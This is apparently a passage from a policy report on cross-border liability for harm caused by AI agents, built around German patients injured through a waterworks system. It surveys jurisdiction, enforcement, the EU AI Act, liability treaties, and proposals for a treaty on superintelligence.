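German courts can hear a tort claim if the injury happened in Germany, so the patients can sue both companies there. They could also sue the developer in California or the pump company in Brazil. Renting servers in Ireland doesn't make the developer an Irish company. But if an Irish subsidiary ran the service, suing it would be useful, because a German judgment against it takes effect in Ireland without a second lawsuit.

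The developer's assets and most of the evidence are in California, but an American judge can dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. The Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people in India, and in 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the claims back there, even though the parent company, Union Carbide, was American. The company settled in India in 1989 for $470 million.

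Under EU rules, a German court normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. For defective products, it usually applies the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. If the victim lives and was harmed in Germany, and the product was on sale there, German law applies under both rules. A Californian judge would weigh the interests of the places involved and might choose differently, which could change the size of the award, since German law has no punitive damages.

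The patients need the agent's logs and the developer's test records. An EU regulation lets a German court request evidence held in Ireland. American law lets people involved in a foreign lawsuit ask a US federal court to order a local company to hand over documents, so the patients could seek the test records without suing in California. A request to Brazil would go through an international convention and could take months, by which time the pump company may have deleted its logs.

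No treaty in force obliges American courts to enforce the German judgment. The United States signed a 2019 Hague convention on the subject but has not ratified it. Under a California statute, the state's courts generally recognise a final foreign award of money without retrying the case, provided the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. The developer could argue that it never chose to do business in Germany, but not if it sells subscriptions there. The patients should therefore collect their €6 million eventually.

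### State-backed developers and anonymous weights

The patients' position would be much worse if a foreign government had built the model. Most countries let people sue a state-owned company over ordinary commercial activity, but not a military laboratory or intelligence agency over its official work. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed an American's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. The relevant exception to immunity required the whole wrong to happen in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly planned and sent the attack from abroad. On that reasoning, a government could harm Americans with an AI agent and remain immune as long as it ran the agent from its own territory.

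A plaintiff who wins a judgment against a state may still be unable to collect, because a state's property has separate protection from seizure. Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion against China in March 2025 over the hoarding of medical equipment during the pandemic, but it then had to find Chinese assets it could legally seize. Evidence is another obstacle, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval.

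If somebody publishes a model's weights anonymously, the patients have no developer to sue. They could ask a court to make the hosting platform reveal who uploaded the files, but the platform may have only a disposable email address. The Brazilian company would then be the only realistic defendant, and the patients would recover only what it could pay.

### How domestic laws apply abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU, which would include the Brazilian pump company even if it had no European office.

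The EU's AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative checks the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the developer breaches its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. The new Product Liability Directive makes a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable for defective products, and its definition of that role seems broad enough to include a representative appointed under the AI Act. Injured Europeans would then have a defendant in the EU to sue, though it might have little money.

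Fines are harder to collect abroad than damages. California's statute on recognizing foreign judgments excludes fines, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI about €95 million between 2022 and 2024 for breaches of data protection law. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, called the Dutch fine "unenforceable". A frontier developer with millions of European customers has more to lose than Clearview, because the European Commission can restrict its access to the EU market.

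South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Foreign AI companies above certain size thresholds, such as an average of a million daily users in the country, must appoint a domestic representative. If the representative breaks the law, the company is responsible. But the maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

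On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the list is final, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

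If the waterworks model were Chinese and on the restricted list, its developer would need a licence to run it in Ireland but not to serve the Brazilian company from servers in China. The German patients would face the same danger either way. The American directive of June 2026, by contrast, covered foreigners' remote access.

### What international law offers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first AI treaty meant to bind its parties. By mid-2025 it had more than a dozen signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members.

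The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and to provide remedies when human rights are violated. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security work, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available. Each country can also choose how to deal with private companies. It has no compensation scheme, so it would add little to the patients' claims.

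An older duty comes from a dispute over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that a country may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another country. Courts have since treated this as a duty of *due diligence*, which requires a government to take reasonable steps to prevent significant harm abroad, including harm by private companies. Germany could argue that the United States had breached this duty by failing to regulate the developer properly.

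That claim would face several difficulties. The main UN text on preventing transboundary harm covers only activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences", so it may not cover software. Only Germany, not the patients, could bring the claim. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so either could refuse to appear.

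Liability treaties for other dangerous activities are more useful because they specify who pays.

| | Nuclear accidents (Paris Convention and its supplement) | Oil spills from tankers (1992 conventions) | Space objects (1972 convention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The reactor's operator, then its government, then the member states jointly | The shipowner, then a fund financed by oil importers | The state that launched the object |
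| Proof of fault | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed for damage on Earth |
| Money available | At least €1.5 billion | Roughly $280 million, or $1 billion in states that joined an extra fund | No limit |
| Where victims claim | Usually the country where the accident happened | The country where the pollution occurred | Through their own government |

Under a treaty like those for nuclear accidents, the German patients would probably have to sue in the developer's home courts, since the treaty might treat the accident as happening where the model was trained or run. Under a treaty like those for oil spills, they could sue at home and enforce the judgment in every member state. Members of the oil treaties also require tankers above a certain size to prove they have insurance before using their ports, even if the ship is registered in a country that hasn't joined. A group of countries could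 similarly require insurance from any developer that wants to sell a frontier model in their markets.

The space liability convention would work best for harm caused by a state-backed AI developer, because it makes the launching state pay for damage even when the launch is private. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The satellite was known to be Soviet, but investigators may not be able to trace an AI agent to a government.

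### Which features could transfer to AI

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, January 2026) compares the nuclear treaties with vaccine compensation, responses to financial crises and environmental law. It sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. Chatbot errors are simple and quick to settle, financial crashes are complex but get a fast response, and environmental damage is complex and gets a slow one. AI can cause all these kinds of harm, so no single scheme would cover them.

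Tran considers four features relevant to AI but finds a drawback in each:

- *Strict liability* spares victims from proving what went wrong inside an opaque system, but it may be unfair to developers and discourage innovation.
- *Compensation funds* can pay for harm that nobody can trace, but they need enough capital and may leave the public paying for private companies' losses.
- *Channelling*, which makes one party responsible for every claim, avoids long disputes but could bankrupt a small company.
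- *International pooling* could pay for larger losses, but rival governments may refuse to share them.

Other parts of the older schemes transfer less well to AI. During the pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines, even in conflict zones, without requiring proof of fault. Tran accepts the no-fault principle for AI but sees a case for full state backing mainly where governments are closely involved, such as when they deploy the system themselves. Copying the Paris Convention's high insurance minimums could also exclude poorer countries. Until the late 1980s, victims in countries that had joined one of the two nuclear conventions had no automatic claim over accidents in countries that had joined the other. Separate AI treaties could repeat that problem.

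Tran's worry about channelling applies most strongly to downstream companies, such as a Southeast Asian start-up that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. A treaty could address this by making only developers above a high computation threshold responsible. These developers are few and comparatively rich, but the start-up's patients would still be unprotected if the start-up used a smaller model or one whose developer nobody could identify. The paper proposes no institution and predicts that competition between the United States and China will make any agreement difficult.

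### Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence

Some campaigners want a treaty to prevent superintelligence. Researchers at MIRI published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American threshold. The coalition would also monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

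Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. If each chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the largest undeclared cluster would need about five years to reach the training limit:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4×10^14) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would later give a record of the whole training run to inspectors, who would rerun parts of it to check that it produced those snapshots. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could hide a large number of them.

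*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a milder approach, in which an international body would certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting companies. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries specialised chips.

Support for a ban extends beyond MIRI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers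 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

The history of arms control gives reasons to doubt that countries would obey an AI treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Inspections would make cheating on an AI treaty harder, but the limit on computation would become less effective as training became more efficient. MIRI would therefore restrict research too, though research is harder for inspectors to verify than the number of chips.

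Tracking chips also works best while few companies can make them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A treaty would therefore be easier to verify if it began before Chinese production grew.

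Enforcement is the hardest problem. MIRI's draft treaty would allow sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Trade restrictions are more credible, but they would do little to stop a large country that makes its own chips and sells its AI mostly at home.

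### Where the main governments stand

None of the four main governments has endorsed such a ban. CSIS found that international summits have shifted from safety to investment and adoption. The commitments that 20 AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit remain voluntary.

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, from the Associated Press (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), reports that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The AP wording is aimed mainly at treaties, while the IANS wording would also cover American laws.

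At the same talks, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would coordinate governance and development rather than limit capabilities.

The United States and China have still made some narrow agreements. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also intended to use the talks to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always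 be involved in military decisions that use AI. These agreements would not help an injured person, but an incident channel could warn one country that an AI agent from the other was out of control.

The EU relies mainly on its own statute and the size of its market. The United Kingdom still has no law on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, so it depends on developers to grant access and report incidents. The committee of MPs found ten gaps in British policy, including no power to stop a release and inadequate ways for victims to obtain compensation, and recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

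Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Britain plans to make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee is collecting evidence on whether it could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

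The committee points out that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still regulate those that sell to British customers by copying the EU, which regulates anyone who enters its market. Foreign headquarters are a much bigger obstacle to regulating open-weight models, which British companies can download from a developer that has no office, customers or assets in Britain.
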